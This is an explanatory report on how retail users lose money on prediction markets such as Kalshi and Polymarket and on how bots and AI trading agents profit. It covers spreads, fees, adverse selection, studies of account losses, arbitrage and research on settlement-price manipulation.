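# Consumer protection when AI trading and betting agents profit from less sophisticated people

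## How does money pass from one player to another in betting and trading?

In betting, and in some kinds of trading, one person's winnings come out of another person's losses. If two friends bet ten dollars on a football match, the loser pays the winner ten dollars. Economists call such a game zero-sum because the players' gains and losses cancel out. If a bookmaker or an exchange takes a cut, the players as a group lose money, and the game is negative-sum. Owning shares is different, because companies earn profits and pay some of them out. But Harris (2015) pointed out in *Trading and Electronic Markets* that even investing in shares is zero-sum when each investor is measured against the market average, and negative-sum after trading costs.

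One player is often a retail trader, a private person using their own money, and the other may be a company, a professional or a program. How the money moves between them depends on the venue.

### Sportsbooks, prediction markets and options exchanges

A sportsbook is a company that sets the odds on a sporting event and takes the other side of its customers' bets. *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?* (Levitt, 2004) found that bookmakers announce a price, seldom change it, and carry large positions on the result. They can profit this way because they predict games better than their customers do. Many people suppose that bookmakers instead adjust the odds until equal money sits on both teams, so that they profit whoever wins. *Market Structure and Prices in Online Betting Markets* (Whelan and Hegarty, 2026) also explains the odds by bookmakers' wish to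 maximise profit rather than avoid risk. A sportsbook's hold is the share of the money staked that it keeps.

A prediction market is an exchange for event contracts, which pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Traders commonly read a price of 30 cents as a 30% chance that the event will happen. The exchange runs an order book, which is a public list of offers, and traders set the prices. A trader who posts an offer is called a maker, and one who accepts it is called a taker.

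*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) gives an example from Kalshi, the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States. On 7 May 2025, Kalshi users were trading on whether consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April. A taker could buy Yes for 32 cents or No for 72 cents. The No offer came from makers who wanted to buy Yes at 28 cents, since one Yes and one No together always pay a dollar. Anyone selling Yes could get 28 cents (the bid), anyone buying it had to pay 32 cents (the ask), and the four-cent gap was the bid-ask spread. When a taker bought Yes, the taker put in 32 cents and the maker put in 68. Kalshi held the dollar until the inflation figure came out, then paid it all to whoever was right.

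Kalshi users always trade against another member and never against the exchange, as Kalshi's *Who are you trading with?* explains, but that member may be a professional. An affiliate, Kalshi Trading, makes markets there, and *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi* (Davis-Diver, 2026) reported that the company also tries to attract quantitative trading firms and hedge funds as makers. It is less clear how much of the order book these firms supply. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) cites a 2025 statement by the exchange that big institutions accounted for only about 5% of matches, and more than 2,000 smaller makers, some of them individuals, accounted for the rest.

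Listed options trade on exchanges too. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date, and a put option gives the right to sell. Suppose a call at $100 costs $2. If the share is at $105 on the last day, the buyer has made $3 and the seller has lost $3. If it is at $99, the seller keeps the $2. Between those two people the contract is as zero-sum as a bet, and options that expire within a day or so closely resemble bets. One practical difference is that the seller of an option can offset the risk by trading the share itself, whereas the maker of a contract on inflation or a celebrity's travel plans usually has nothing comparable to trade. Another is that a trading firm often pays a retail customer's broker for sending it the order, an arrangement known as payment for order flow.

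### The price of a coin flip

Standard American odds, which sportsbooks write as −110, require a bettor to risk $110 to win $100. If the bettor wins with probability *p*, the average profit is 100*p* − 110(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is 110/210, or 52.4%. A bettor on a fair coin flip wins half the time and so loses $5 on average, about 4.5% of the stake. The sportsbook collects this loss. If one customer bets on heads and another on tails, they stake $220 together, the winner collects $210, and the sportsbook keeps $10, an average of $5 per customer.

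On an exchange, a maker might offer to buy heads on the same coin at 49 cents and sell it at 51. That two-cent spread is fairly narrow. InGame (2026), a trade publication, put the usual spread at one to two cents for popular contracts and five to ten cents or more for obscure ones. The exchange also charges a fee. In a 2022 filing with its federal regulator, Kalshi gave the taker's fee as 0.07 × *P* × (1 − *P*) dollars per contract, where *P* is the price, and that formula still applies. Makers pay a quarter of that in some markets and nothing in the others.

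A taker who buys heads at 51 cents also pays the exchange a fee of 1.75 cents, for a total of 52.75 cents on a contract worth 50 cents. The average loss is 2.75 cents, or 5.2% of what the taker paid, which is slightly worse than at the sportsbook. One cent of that loss goes to the maker, who has in effect bought tails at 49 cents. The maker pays a fee of 0.44 cents and keeps the remaining 0.56 cents.

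| Bet on a fair coin | Cost of a $1 payout, fee included | Average result as share of outlay |
|---|---|---|
| Sportsbook at −110 | 52.38¢ | −4.5% |
| Kalshi taker, 2¢ spread | 52.75¢ | −5.2% |
| Polymarket US taker, 2¢ spread | 52.25¢ | −4.3% |
| Kalshi taker, 10¢ spread | 56.73¢ | −11.9% |
| Kalshi maker, 2¢ spread | 49.44¢ | +1.1% |

The middle column also shows how often a bettor must be right to break even. Someone who pays 52.75 cents, for example, must be right 52.75% of the time. Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, charges takers less, which brings the cost just below the sportsbook's. In a thin market, the spread matters far more than any fee.

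These small sums per contract add up. *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (Tupikova, 2026) reported $18.2 million in fees for one day in September 2026. The headline volume of $3.01 billion is a poor guide to the money at risk that day, because it counts contracts at their full payout. Long-shot parlays, combined bets that pay only if every part wins, made up 38% of that volume on just $4.1 million of stakes.

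### Why makers fear some takers and welcome others

The maker's half-cent is safe only while the takers know no more about the coin than the maker does. Suppose one taker in ten has seen it land. At an ask of 51 cents, that person buys heads only when heads has come up, and the maker loses 49 cents. The other nine takers overpay by a cent each, which covers only nine cents of the loss. To break even before fees, the maker has to raise the ask to 55 cents. The maker then loses 45 cents to the insider and gains five cents from each of the other nine, which also totals 45. In general, if a share α of takers know the result and the rest pick a side at random, the break-even ask is (1 + α)/2, the bid is (1 − α)/2, and the spread is α.

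This is adverse selection, in which an offer open to everyone attracts the people for whom it is a bargain. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) traces the idea to Bagehot, who in 1971 explained the spread as a maker's compensation for losses to better-informed traders. Copeland and Galai later treated a standing quote as an option that the maker gives away to anyone with better information, and Glosten and Milgrom showed that a spread would remain even if running a market cost nothing. Uninformed traders bear these losses because, as Harris put it, dealers widen their spreads to recover from all traders what they lose to the informed ones.

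A contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl in February 2026 attracted both kinds of taker. Bartlett and O'Hara, drawing on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, recount that Bezos's stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event and that fraternity brothers then bought No. The price of Yes fell from about 70 cents to 30. Makers lost money on those early trades. But over the life of the contract, takers bought 518,000 Yes contracts against 370,000 No, many of them on little more than a hunch, and makers made $29,274 overall. On a similar contract about the actor Mark Wahlberg, who also did not attend, makers earned $1.18 million.

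Bartlett and O'Hara write the maker's position as a condition for staying in business:

*s* + (1 − α)σ ≥ αℓ

Here *s* is income from the spread per contract, σ is the surplus on a contract with an uninformed taker who overpays, and ℓ is the loss on a contract with an informed one. The coin example had no σ because the uninformed chose heads or tails at random, so a wider spread was the maker's only defence. If the uninformed lean predictably towards one side, the maker can take the other side, hold it until the event and profit even on a narrow spread. *Who Aggregates Information?* (Zang, Andrade and Nakajima, 2026) provides direct evidence of this on Polymarket. Over about a day of trading in the platform's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, persistent makers earned 91.4% of their profit at settlement and under 9% from buying and selling beforehand. This sample covers only one fast-moving type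 of contract, but the paper cites the same pattern across the whole platform.

Makers can also protect themselves by reacting quickly. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (Feil and Nendel, 2026) notes that makers in an order book can change or cancel their quotes whenever news arrives. If a maker is slow, a faster trader can trade at the stale price. The effect is visible during live sport. InGame quotes an observer describing spreads that tighten during a television timeout and widen as soon as the ball is back in play, while a traditional sportsbook stays at −110 throughout.

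### Why anyone trades at all

A careful taker should also ask why a stranger is willing to sell heads at 51 cents. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, formalized this suspicion in what economists now call the no-trade theorem. The theorem applies when traders dislike risk, have already made every trade they need for insurance or other practical purposes, and agree on how to interpret evidence. It must also be common knowledge that both sides accept the deal, meaning that each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Under these conditions, new private information gives them no reason to trade.

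In the paper's example, Ann and Ben consider an even one-dollar bet, which Ann wins if the outcome is A and Ben wins if it is B. Five background situations are possible, and each person gets only a partial clue about which one holds.

| Situation | Chance of this situation with A | Chance of this situation with B | Ann's clue | Ben's clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5% | 15% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
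| 3 | 5% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15% | 5% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

If the true situation is 3, Ann's clue makes A twice as likely as B, Ben's clue makes B twice as likely as A, and both are keen to bet. But Ben would refuse in situation 1, where A is the strong favourite. So if Ann held the clue "1 or 2" and Ben accepted, she would know that she was in situation 2, where she usually loses, and she would refuse. By the same logic, Ben refuses on the clue "4 or 5". Ann, who actually holds "3 or 4", can therefore work out that Ben would refuse in situation 4. If he accepts, she must be in situation 3, where the chances are even. She no longer has a two-to-one advantage, so she declines if she dislikes risk at all. One economist named the result after Groucho Marx, who said he would not join a club that would have him as a member.

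People trade in enormous volume, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail, and the ways they fail explain why people trade. Some people are hedging, paying to get rid of a risk they have elsewhere. Some enjoy betting. Others are wrong about the odds or about what the other side's willingness to trade implies. They need not be stupid to make such errors. In the model of betting exchanges in Whelan's *Agreeing to Disagree*, people's beliefs differ but are right on average, and the confident ones become takers, accepting slightly worse prices in return for certainty. The theorem does rule out a market made up only of well-informed people trying to profit from one another. Harris drew the same conclusion about fund managers, who can profit only if someone else is willing to trade with them.

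The mix of the three motives, hedging, fun and error, is an empirical question and surely varies by venue. Some options traders are hedging. Kalshi says that some of its users are too, and that they typically pay a slight premium, but few people own anything that loses value when a particular basketball team loses. Gouker and Ramsey (2026), in *The Moat For Prediction Markets Is Trading, Not Pricing*, judge from the history of online sports betting that most customers want to gamble and care little about getting the best price. That leaves fun and error as the motives for most sports bets, and an observer can't easily tell them apart, because a person who enjoys a bet usually also thinks it has a decent chance.

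### Losing money and being worse off

A trade can be zero-sum in dollars and still leave both sides better off. In an example from the blog Interfluidity, a firm called WhizCo will expand into Europe only if it can insure itself against currency swings. It loses money on its currency contracts every time, but it is still better off because the European business is profitable and would not exist without them. The speculators who took the other side are also better off, and their profit is payment for providing that insurance.

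A bettor can similarly be paying for entertainment. The $110 bet on a coin costs $5 on average, which is less than a cinema ticket, and someone who knows that and enjoys the evening more for it has no reason to complain. But a bettor who wrongly believes that they can call 55% of such bets correctly expects to gain $5.50 on each one, while losing $5 on average. This person never agreed to pay for entertainment, so their decision to bet is no evidence that the entertainment was worth the price. The trading record looks the same in both cases, so it can't show whether a loss was a fair purchase or a mistake.

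### Bots, AI agents and "less sophisticated" people

A bot is any program that places trades or bets without a person approving each one. Many follow a few fixed rules. A market-making bot, for example, might quote one cent either side of a reference price and shift both quotes whenever the reference moves. An AI agent is a bot whose decisions come from a trained model pursuing a goal, such as profit, and not only from fixed rules. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a framework for testing trading agents on past Kalshi markets, includes an agent built on a language model. Its instructions set the goal of maximising profit, list the fees, and recommend maker orders because they are four times cheaper, but the model has to judge which contracts are mispriced. The line between rule-based bots and AI agents is blurred in practice, since a bot may combine a learned forecast with fixed rules for quoting.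 Harris noted in 2015 that electronic traders often trained their systems by machine learning.

The phrase "less sophisticated" covers several different disadvantages. People may have less information, like those who bought Yes on Bezos while the fraternity was selling. They may be slower, and still be reading the news after the price has moved. They may be worse calibrated, so that events they consider 30% likely happen more or less often than that. Bagehot called such traders "quasi-informed", meaning that they wrongly think they know something. Or they may have less self-control, and keep betting longer than they would have wished. Kalshi offers trading breaks, voluntary self-exclusion and personal deposit caps, but these would not help with the other three problems.

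A person can have one of these disadvantages without the others. For example, a statistician can make perfectly calibrated probability estimates but be unable to stop betting or trading. Professionals can also be at a disadvantage to amateurs. In the first days of the Bezos market, students with a tip were better informed than any professional quoting prices against them.

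## How much do ordinary users lose on prediction markets?

Most accounts on prediction markets lose money, though usually only a little. The evidence is best for Polymarket, because it settles trades on a blockchain, a public ledger from which researchers can work out each account's profit or loss. Kalshi has never released comparable account data, so research on it mostly compares traders who post offers (makers) with traders who accept them (takers).

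Polymarket calls its accounts wallets. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) cautions that one person may use several wallets and several people may share one. A professional with 50 profitable wallets would therefore count as 50 winners in the figures.

### Profits and losses on Polymarket

*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) analyses 588 million Polymarket trades, worth $67 billion, from November 2022 to 29 March 2026. It calculates an account's profit from both its cash and the current market value of the contracts it still holds, so a gain can appear before the event has happened. *Polymarket Users* (Grégoire, 2026), the public release of the data, notes that the main figures include the wash trading the team detected, in which a person trades with themselves, usually to inflate volume. Wash trading creates no profit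 overall, but it can turn one of that person's wallets into a winner and another into a loser.

The main finding of *Who Wins and Who Loses In Prediction Markets?* (2026) is that the top 1% of profitable users captured 76.5% of all profits. "All profits" here means the winners' total gains, because gains and losses roughly cancel out across the platform. People often misquote this figure, and HEC Paris' seminar notice for the paper shortened the group to "the top 1% of users". The paper covered 2.4 million users, of whom 68.8% lost money, according to BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*. That leaves about 750,000 in profit. The top 1% of those is about 7,500 accounts, or roughly 0.3% of all users, while 1% of all users would be 24,000.

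The reported share of users who lost money has also changed between versions of the study. *Study: You Are Almost Certainly Not Making Money At Polymarket* (Edelstein, 2026) described an earlier draft in which 70.8% of users had lost money and the top 1% had taken 84% of the gains. By August, three of the four co-authors were telling Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026) that about 40% of users were in profit, so at most about 60% had lost. Grégoire's data include five measures of each account's profit, two of which cover only settled markets, so the choice of measure may explain some of the change. The top 0.1% took about half of all gains in both later accounts of the study.

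The *Wall Street Journal* examined 1.6 million accounts and found that over 70% lost money, according to Hello Rookie's *WSJ Investigation*. In *Beyond Profit Rankings*, a paper for a 2027 conference, Jia and Sun studied 1.54 million wallets in 2026 up to 17 October and found that 68.7% lost money. They attribute 89.2% of the winnings to the top 1%. They describe this group in one place as the top 1% of profitable wallets, but elsewhere they count 15,412 wallets in it, which is 1% of all wallets. Using the larger group may partly explain why their figure is higher than 76.5%.

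The highest estimate, reported in Blockport's *Most Polymarket Traders Lose Money; 0.04% Took $3.7B*, is the analyst Andrey Sergeenkov's finding that 84.1% of 2.5 million wallets had made no profit. He explained that his figure is higher because other analysts overlook "splits" and "merges". A Polymarket user can split a dollar into one Yes share and one No share, or merge such a pair back into a dollar. Someone who splits a dollar and sells the No share for 40 cents has in effect paid 60 cents for the Yes share. An analyst who looks only at trades will record the 40 cents received but miss the dollar spent, so the account will look more profitable than it is.

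The most useful source on the size of users' losses is Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026), which followed 11,989 active accounts from 7 May to 19 June 2026. The typical account made 46 trades, at an average of $6.50 each. It spent a little over $600 and lost less than $2. While 56% of accounts lost money and 44% made some, 58% ended within $100 of where they started.

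| Count | Accounts | Share losing | Who made the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akey and colleagues | 2.4 million | 68.8%; at most about 60% by August | Top 1% of profitable accounts took 76.5% |
| *Wall Street Journal*, via Hello Rookie | 1.6 million | Over 70% | Top 0.1% took 67% |
| Jia and Sun | 1.54 million | 68.7% | Top 1% took 89.2% |
| Sergeenkov, via Blockport | 2.5 million | 84.1% made no profit | 2% had ever made over $1,000 |
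| Pew Research Center | 11,989 | 56% over six weeks | 7% made over $1,000 |

Some people do lose a lot. In the Pew sample, 9% lost more than $1,000 in six weeks. Among the busiest accounts, with at least 1,000 trades, 33% lost more than $1,000 and 27% made more than $1,000. *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains* (Silverman, Popper and Patino) examined every wallet active since the start of 2025 and found more than 100,000 that had lost at least $1,000. None of these studies shows what share of a person's income or savings such a loss represents.

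Pew drew its sample from the most recent trades on ten busy events, so the sample was more likely to include frequent traders and missed people who had already lost their money and left. This sampling and the short six-week period both affect the comparison between Pew's 56% and the higher shares in the other studies.

### How much of this is luck?

Unequal bet sizes can concentrate profits even when nobody has any skill, so these numbers do not prove that a skilled few are taking money from everyone else. Suppose 1,000 people each bet once on a fair coin, ten of them staking $1,000 and the other 990 staking $3. On average, five of the big bettors win $5,000 between them, and 495 of the small ones win $1,485, so 1% of the winners take 77% of the profits. Activity on Polymarket is about this unequal. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the top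 1% of more than 3.1 million wallets accounted for 79.2% of financial participation.

The share of users who lose money is no better as a measure of skill. The Kalshi taker in the earlier example, who pays 52.75 cents, fee included, for a fair coin flip, has a 62% chance of being behind after ten such bets, 69% after 100, and 96% after 1,000. Ordinary trading costs alone could therefore produce a figure like 69%, even if all traders were equally skilled. These odds also suggest that many of the busiest accounts in the Pew sample were not ordinary takers paying these costs, since at least 27% of them made money.

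How people trade is better evidence of skill. Akey and colleagues found that successful traders use limit orders, which wait at a stated price as a maker's offers do, and that these orders tend to turn out well once the result is known. Unsuccessful traders use market orders, which accept whatever price is available. According to zhuanfeng's summary of the paper (2026), about one in five losing traders had picked the right side but lost mainly through poor execution. For example, someone might buy Yes at 60 cents, lose their nerve and sell at 50, and then see the event happen. But posting offers doesn't guarantee success. Three of the paper's authors told Investments & Wealth Review that the biggest losers on Polymarket make markets too.

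Researchers disagree about whether traders' success lasts. Gómez-Cram and co-authors, from London Business School and Yale, found that roughly 3% of accounts drive most of the movement in prices towards the true outcome. Wilkins, in *If You Bet on Polymarket, This New Study May Cause You Physical Pain*, describes these as highly skilled traders whose winnings come from everyone else. But Akey and colleagues found that monthly performance was only modestly persistent, and that even this might reflect sample selection rather than skill. A month-to-month comparison includes only accounts that trade in both months. People who lose may quit, so the remaining accounts are not typical, and success can look more lasting than it is.

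The two findings can both be true. A skilled trader can easily have a bad month, because a month contains few independent bets, and a small skilled group would barely change an average over all accounts. Gómez-Cram and co-authors instead single out the skilled accounts and study their effect on prices. This approach risks mistaking luck for skill. If all 2.4 million accounts were guessing, a test with a 1% false positive rate would still label 24,000 of them skilled.

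Jia and Sun first looked for wallets that had won at least 65% of their bets on 20 or more events over 180 days, among other conditions, and found 1,101. They stress that passing this screen does not prove skill, partly because bets are often linked. A person who backs ten candidates from the same party on the same night may have made only one good prediction. In simulations, tests that ignored such links had a false discovery rate of between 12.5% and 39.4%. A stricter test that accounted for them had a rate of 0.6% or less.

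There is less disagreement about the biggest winners. Akey found that they won too often for luck to be a likely explanation, according to a *Washington Post* passage quoted in Slashdot's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money, While Top 1% Claim 76.5% of Gains* (2026). Insider trading is also an unlikely explanation, according to the latest version of the paper. Skill, speed and careful pricing are the obvious alternatives, and some of these accounts are bots.

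Whether the winners are skilled or lucky matters for consumer protection, because an ordinary user would have no special reason to worry about trading with people who were just lucky. Comparing makers with takers largely avoids the problem of telling skill from luck, because luck should mostly average out over tens of millions of trades.

### What takers lose on Kalshi

Becker's *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets* compares the returns of takers and makers across 72.1 million Kalshi trades from 2021 to 2025, worth $18.26 billion. The average excess return, which is the difference between what a contract paid and what its price implied it would pay, was −1.12% for takers and +1.12% for makers. These figures are equal and opposite because they exclude the exchange's fees, which would make the takers' result worse.

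A transfer of about 1% is small for a single trade, but takers did not all lose at the same rate. In data on 300,000 Kalshi contracts, Bürgi and colleagues found very large average losses on contracts priced below 10 cents and small profits on some of the more expensive ones. Makers did better than takers, but they also did badly on cheap contracts. Makers have the advantage of naming the price, but this does not help much if the contract is a poor buy at that price. The preference for Yes that earned makers so much on the Bezos contract is also widespread. Across 41.6 million trades, Bartlett and O'Hara found that it let makers earn twice as much per contract in markets about a single person or company as in broader ones, although spreads were only modestly wider.

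In the Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026), Brad Lipton and Toyosi Odusola analysed more than 400 million trades, with over $32 billion in volume, from July 2021 to May 2026. They estimated that takers lost $583.5 million, including $371.6 million on sports. Exotic contracts, mostly parlays, accounted for over $100 million.

The headline calls these takers "ordinary users", which is an assumption. Takers can include professionals who trade on stale prices, while hobbyists who post offers and wait are makers. The $583.5 million is also a net figure, equal to some takers' losses minus other takers' profits. If professional takers made $200 million, for instance, the other takers lost $783.5 million, but if the professionals lost money as takers, the others lost less than $583.5 million. Winnings were uneven, as 63.2% of takers'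 revenue went to the 6.3% of orders worth $200 or more. This suggests that the takers were a mixed group, although large orders need not come from professionals.

A loss of $583.5 million is only 1.8% of $32 billion, but the same article cites a study in which the median prediction market user lost 8% of what they bet. Part of the gap may come from how Kalshi counts volume. If the $32 billion values each contract at its full one-dollar payout, as Kalshi's headline volume does, takers staked much less. At an average price of 50 cents, they would have staked $16 billion and lost 3.6% of it.

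The rest of the gap can arise because the overall loss rate gives more weight to people who bet more. A few large, fairly careful traders can therefore pull it well below what most users lose. If nine people each bet $100 and lose 8%, and a tenth bets $9,100 and loses $108 (about 1.2%), the median user loses 8%, but the group loses $180 of the $10,000 it bet, or 1.8%.

The median loss of 8% is the more relevant number for an ordinary user, but it is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that the typical Polymarket account spent about $600 and lost less than $2. An 8% loss on $600 would be about $48. The comparison is rough, because the account with the median loss may not be the one with the median spending, and the two studies may cover different platforms and periods. But the gap is large enough that 8% is not a settled figure for all prediction markets.

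Such estimates have since become harder to check for Kalshi. Lipton and Odusola took their data from Dune, an analytics company and official Kalshi partner that offered detailed tables to the public. On 13 May 2026, while they were still working, the sports business outlet Sportico used the same source to report that retail bettors had lost $117 million on Kalshi parlays in 2026 alone. Dune disabled the public tables two days later, and on 20 May it launched a new database that put the Kalshi data behind a $40,000 paywall. Dune denies that these changes had anything to do with the article. Kalshi still offers trade data through a public interface, but Lipton and Odusola found that there is too much of it for programs on a regular computer to handle. Even with every trade, researchers could not tell how many individual Kalshi users lose, or how much.

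### The 2026 midterm elections

The most recent evidence on losses comes from the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a group that uses data to expose corruption and corporate secrecy. It examined Polymarket bets on the American midterm elections of November 2026. According to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*, more than half of accounts lost money, and the top 1% took 91% of the profits, roughly $23 million.

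This is an even higher concentration than Akey and colleagues found for the whole platform, but an election is a particularly bad test of skill. Results in many races depend on the same national mood, so a few people who bet heavily on one party can together win almost everything. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's earlier briefing, *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026), also showed that betting on these elections was already very concentrated.

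Election markets made up only 3.4% of Polymarket's trading volume in the final month before the midterms, compared with 77% before the 2024 presidential election, according to TickFoundry's *The midterms are 3% of Polymarket* (2026). Most ordinary users who lost money on Polymarket that month probably lost it on other markets, most likely sports.

### Are prediction markets worse than other ways to bet?

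Lipton and Odusola argue that ordinary people lose more on prediction markets than in other forms of gambling. They compare the median prediction-market user's 8% loss with the median sportsbook user's 5% loss and with the 6.55% that the average Nevada slot machine keeps. The sportsbook comparison is fair because both figures are for the median user. But the slot machine figure is a share of all the money players put in, so it should be compared with the 1.8% to 3.6% that Kalshi takers lost overall. By that measure, people lose more per dollar on slot machines.

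A person's total loss depends on how much they bet as well as the cost per dollar. Someone who bets $5,000 a year and loses 3% of it loses $150, while someone who bets $1,000 and loses 8% loses $80. A market with lower costs can therefore be more expensive for its users if it leads them to trade more often.

Before the *Wall Street Journal* published its analysis, Kalshi circulated a chart comparing prediction markets with sportsbooks and with day trading in shares, options and futures. Predicted, a newsletter about the industry, reported that prediction market users appeared less likely to lose money than the other groups, but cautioned that the data were imperfect and went back decades. The comparison also depends on how long each group was followed, because people who keep making bets with a negative expected return become more likely to be behind. A study that follows day traders for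 years will find a larger share of losers than one that follows new Kalshi users for months, even if both groups trade equally badly.

Kalshi's chart shows the share of users who lose money, while the Roosevelt comparison looks at the share of their money that users lose. Both could be correct, because a platform where most users lose a little and a few win a lot can have a larger share of losing users than one where half break even and half lose heavily.

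Advisor Perspectives (2026) accepts that most Polymarket users lose and that a few take most of the gains, but calls these facts meaningless because the same is true of other betting and derivatives markets. For instance, 1.3% of daily fantasy sports players took 91% of the profits in 2015, and 97% of Brazilian futures traders who kept trading for more than 300 days lost money. The article also cites a *Washington Post* analysis that found Polymarket users lost at about the same rate as British online sports bettors.

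These comparisons are a good answer to the claim that prediction markets are uniquely bad, but a weaker answer to the complaint that ordinary people lose money on them, since ordinary people lose in every market on the list. British sports betting is also heavily regulated as gambling, whereas Kalshi and Polymarket officials told Fortune (2026), in a report on election contracts, that trading on their platforms is not gambling.

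## Do AI agents collect this money, and what gives them their edge?

On Polymarket, very active accounts that look automated make money as a group, and all other accounts combined lose it. It is harder to tell how much AI contributes to this, because a program can profit from being fast and well funded without forecasting anything.

### Who counts as a bot

Polymarket's public ledger does not show what software, if any, controls a wallet, so researchers must infer this from its trades. Joshua Della Vedova, of the University of San Diego's business school, labels a wallet a bot if it averages at least 50 trades per active day or makes at least 1,000 trades in total. His data run from November 2022 to February 2026. LeCompte reports in *Prediction Versus Execution* that this method labels 73,935 of about 1.98 million wallets, or 3.7%, as bots.

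Silverman and colleagues applied this definition to wallets active since the start of 2025. The typical bot made 89 trades per active day, compared with 2.2 for other wallets, and the busiest accounts produced most of the trading volume. Bots made a net $131 million, and the other wallets lost the same amount. Most bots lost money, but 823 bot accounts made more than $100,000 each and accounted for most of the gains.

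The definition measures trading activity, which is only loosely related to automation and even less to AI. A person who made one trade a day throughout Della Vedova's data would pass 1,000 trades and count as a bot, while an AI agent that spends several minutes researching each trade might make too few to count. The definition also excludes traders who run out of money before they reach 1,000 trades, which may make bots look more profitable than they are.

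### Right less often, but richer

Della Vedova found that bots made $133 million and retail traders lost money, even though bots picked the winning side 49.9% of the time and retail traders 51.3%, according to the abstract in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* On average, bots bought more than eight days before a contract was decided, and casual traders about three days before. This difference in timing accounted for roughly 70% of the bots' advantage. The rest came from earning the spread and getting better prices.

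Winning a larger share of bets doesn't show skill if the contracts cost more. A trader who pays 85 cents for a contract that pays $1 has to be right 85% of the time to break even. A person who buys only strong favourites will usually be right and can still lose money. Once Della Vedova allowed for the prices people paid, no group was more accurate than those prices implied.

He concludes that profits come from "execution, not information", but the two are hard to separate. If prices were fair at every moment, a contract bought at 50 cents and one bought later at 85 would both break even on average, before costs. Buying early is profitable only if the early price is too low. He counts this profit as timing, but a trader who regularly buys at such prices may be good at forecasting.

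The pattern also differs between markets. In a study of 14.1 million listed option contracts, Della Vedova again found that forecasting and execution were largely separate skills, but the more accurate traders did earn more.

### Where the profit comes from

Market making is the most familiar source of profit, but it can leave the maker with a large position on one side. A maker with too many Yes contracts might lower its quotes from 49 and 51 cents to 48 and 50 to attract buyers and discourage sellers. In simulations by Feil and Nendel, a maker that adjusted its quotes optimally took much less risk than one that only pursued the next profitable trade, and gave up little expected profit. Programs are well suited to this work because the best quotes keep changing.

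Market makers can profit even from a perfectly rational person, who will pay the spread to hedge immediately. But bias can make market making much more profitable, as Bartlett and O'Hara found with the preference for Yes on Kalshi.

Arbitrage means buying a set of contracts that must pay more than they cost. If Yes costs 47 cents and No costs 51, a trader can buy both for 98 cents and be certain to receive a dollar. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) also describes arbitrage between linked markets, such as one on which party wins a state and another on the winning margin. If "Republican wins" costs 40 cents and the contracts covering every possible Democratic margin cost 55 cents together, a trader can buy the whole set for 95 cents, and one of the contracts must pay a dollar. The paper estimated that arbitrage traders took about $40 million from Polymarket between April 2024 and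 April 2025, as Chepkova (2026) reported in *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground*.

Arbitrage opportunities can be rare and small. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) used the fact that a basketball team cannot win by two or more points without winning the game. If a contract on the favourite winning by two or more costs more than one on it winning at all, a trader can profit by buying both "favourite wins" and "underdog wins or loses by one", because at least one of them will pay. The study examined 8.59 million market states and found 290 such opportunities, mostly in the last minutes of games. The median return was about 1%, and so few contracts were on offer at those prices that a trader could invest only small sums. The inconsistent prices that arbitrage needs can also arise without bias, for instance when one quote changes a second later than another.

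Traders can also profit from speed alone. For example, a contract might pay if Bitcoin rises over 15 minutes. If Bitcoin jumps on a large exchange, Yes might now be worth 70 cents while an offer to sell it at 52 is still open on Polymarket. The first trader to accept gains 18 cents on average. Chepkova describes a wallet that reportedly turned about $300 into more than $400,000 within a month by trading this way. That wallet is well known because it did so well, so it is a poor guide to what fast traders usually earn. Whoever posted the old offer loses, and that may be another bot and need not be someone with a bias.

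Better forecasting is the source of profit most closely tied to AI. A trader who buys a contract at 30 cents and correctly judges it to be worth 40 gains ten cents on average, before costs. The price has to be wrong, but the reason can be that other traders lack information rather than that they are biased. Sportsbooks often limit or ban people who win consistently, but Polymarket does not (Chepkova, 2026, *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows*), so a good forecaster can keep trading there.

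### Pushing the price that settles a contract

A trader can also profit by changing the outcome of the bet. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays a dollar if Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. If Bitcoin is just below its starting price in the final seconds, someone who holds the contract can buy enough Bitcoin to push the price above that level.

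*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found evidence that traders did this. After the contract launched, net order flow on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. Part of the resulting price movement reversed within the next ten seconds, whereas a reaction to real news would have lasted.

The researchers classified the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading as manipulated. When that trading pushed against a side with at least a 90% chance of winning at market prices, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. Across the manipulated windows, 821 wallets made $8.2 million, retail traders lost $7.6 million and market makers lost $0.6 million.

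Dai and colleagues identified the 821 wallets by their profits in those windows, so the group was bound to look successful. Better evidence comes from a rule change in August 2026, when Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price. It soon extended the averaging period to the last 60 seconds, so a ten-second push moved the settlement price only a sixth as much. The unusual trading largely disappeared, and the pushes that remained no longer changed who won.

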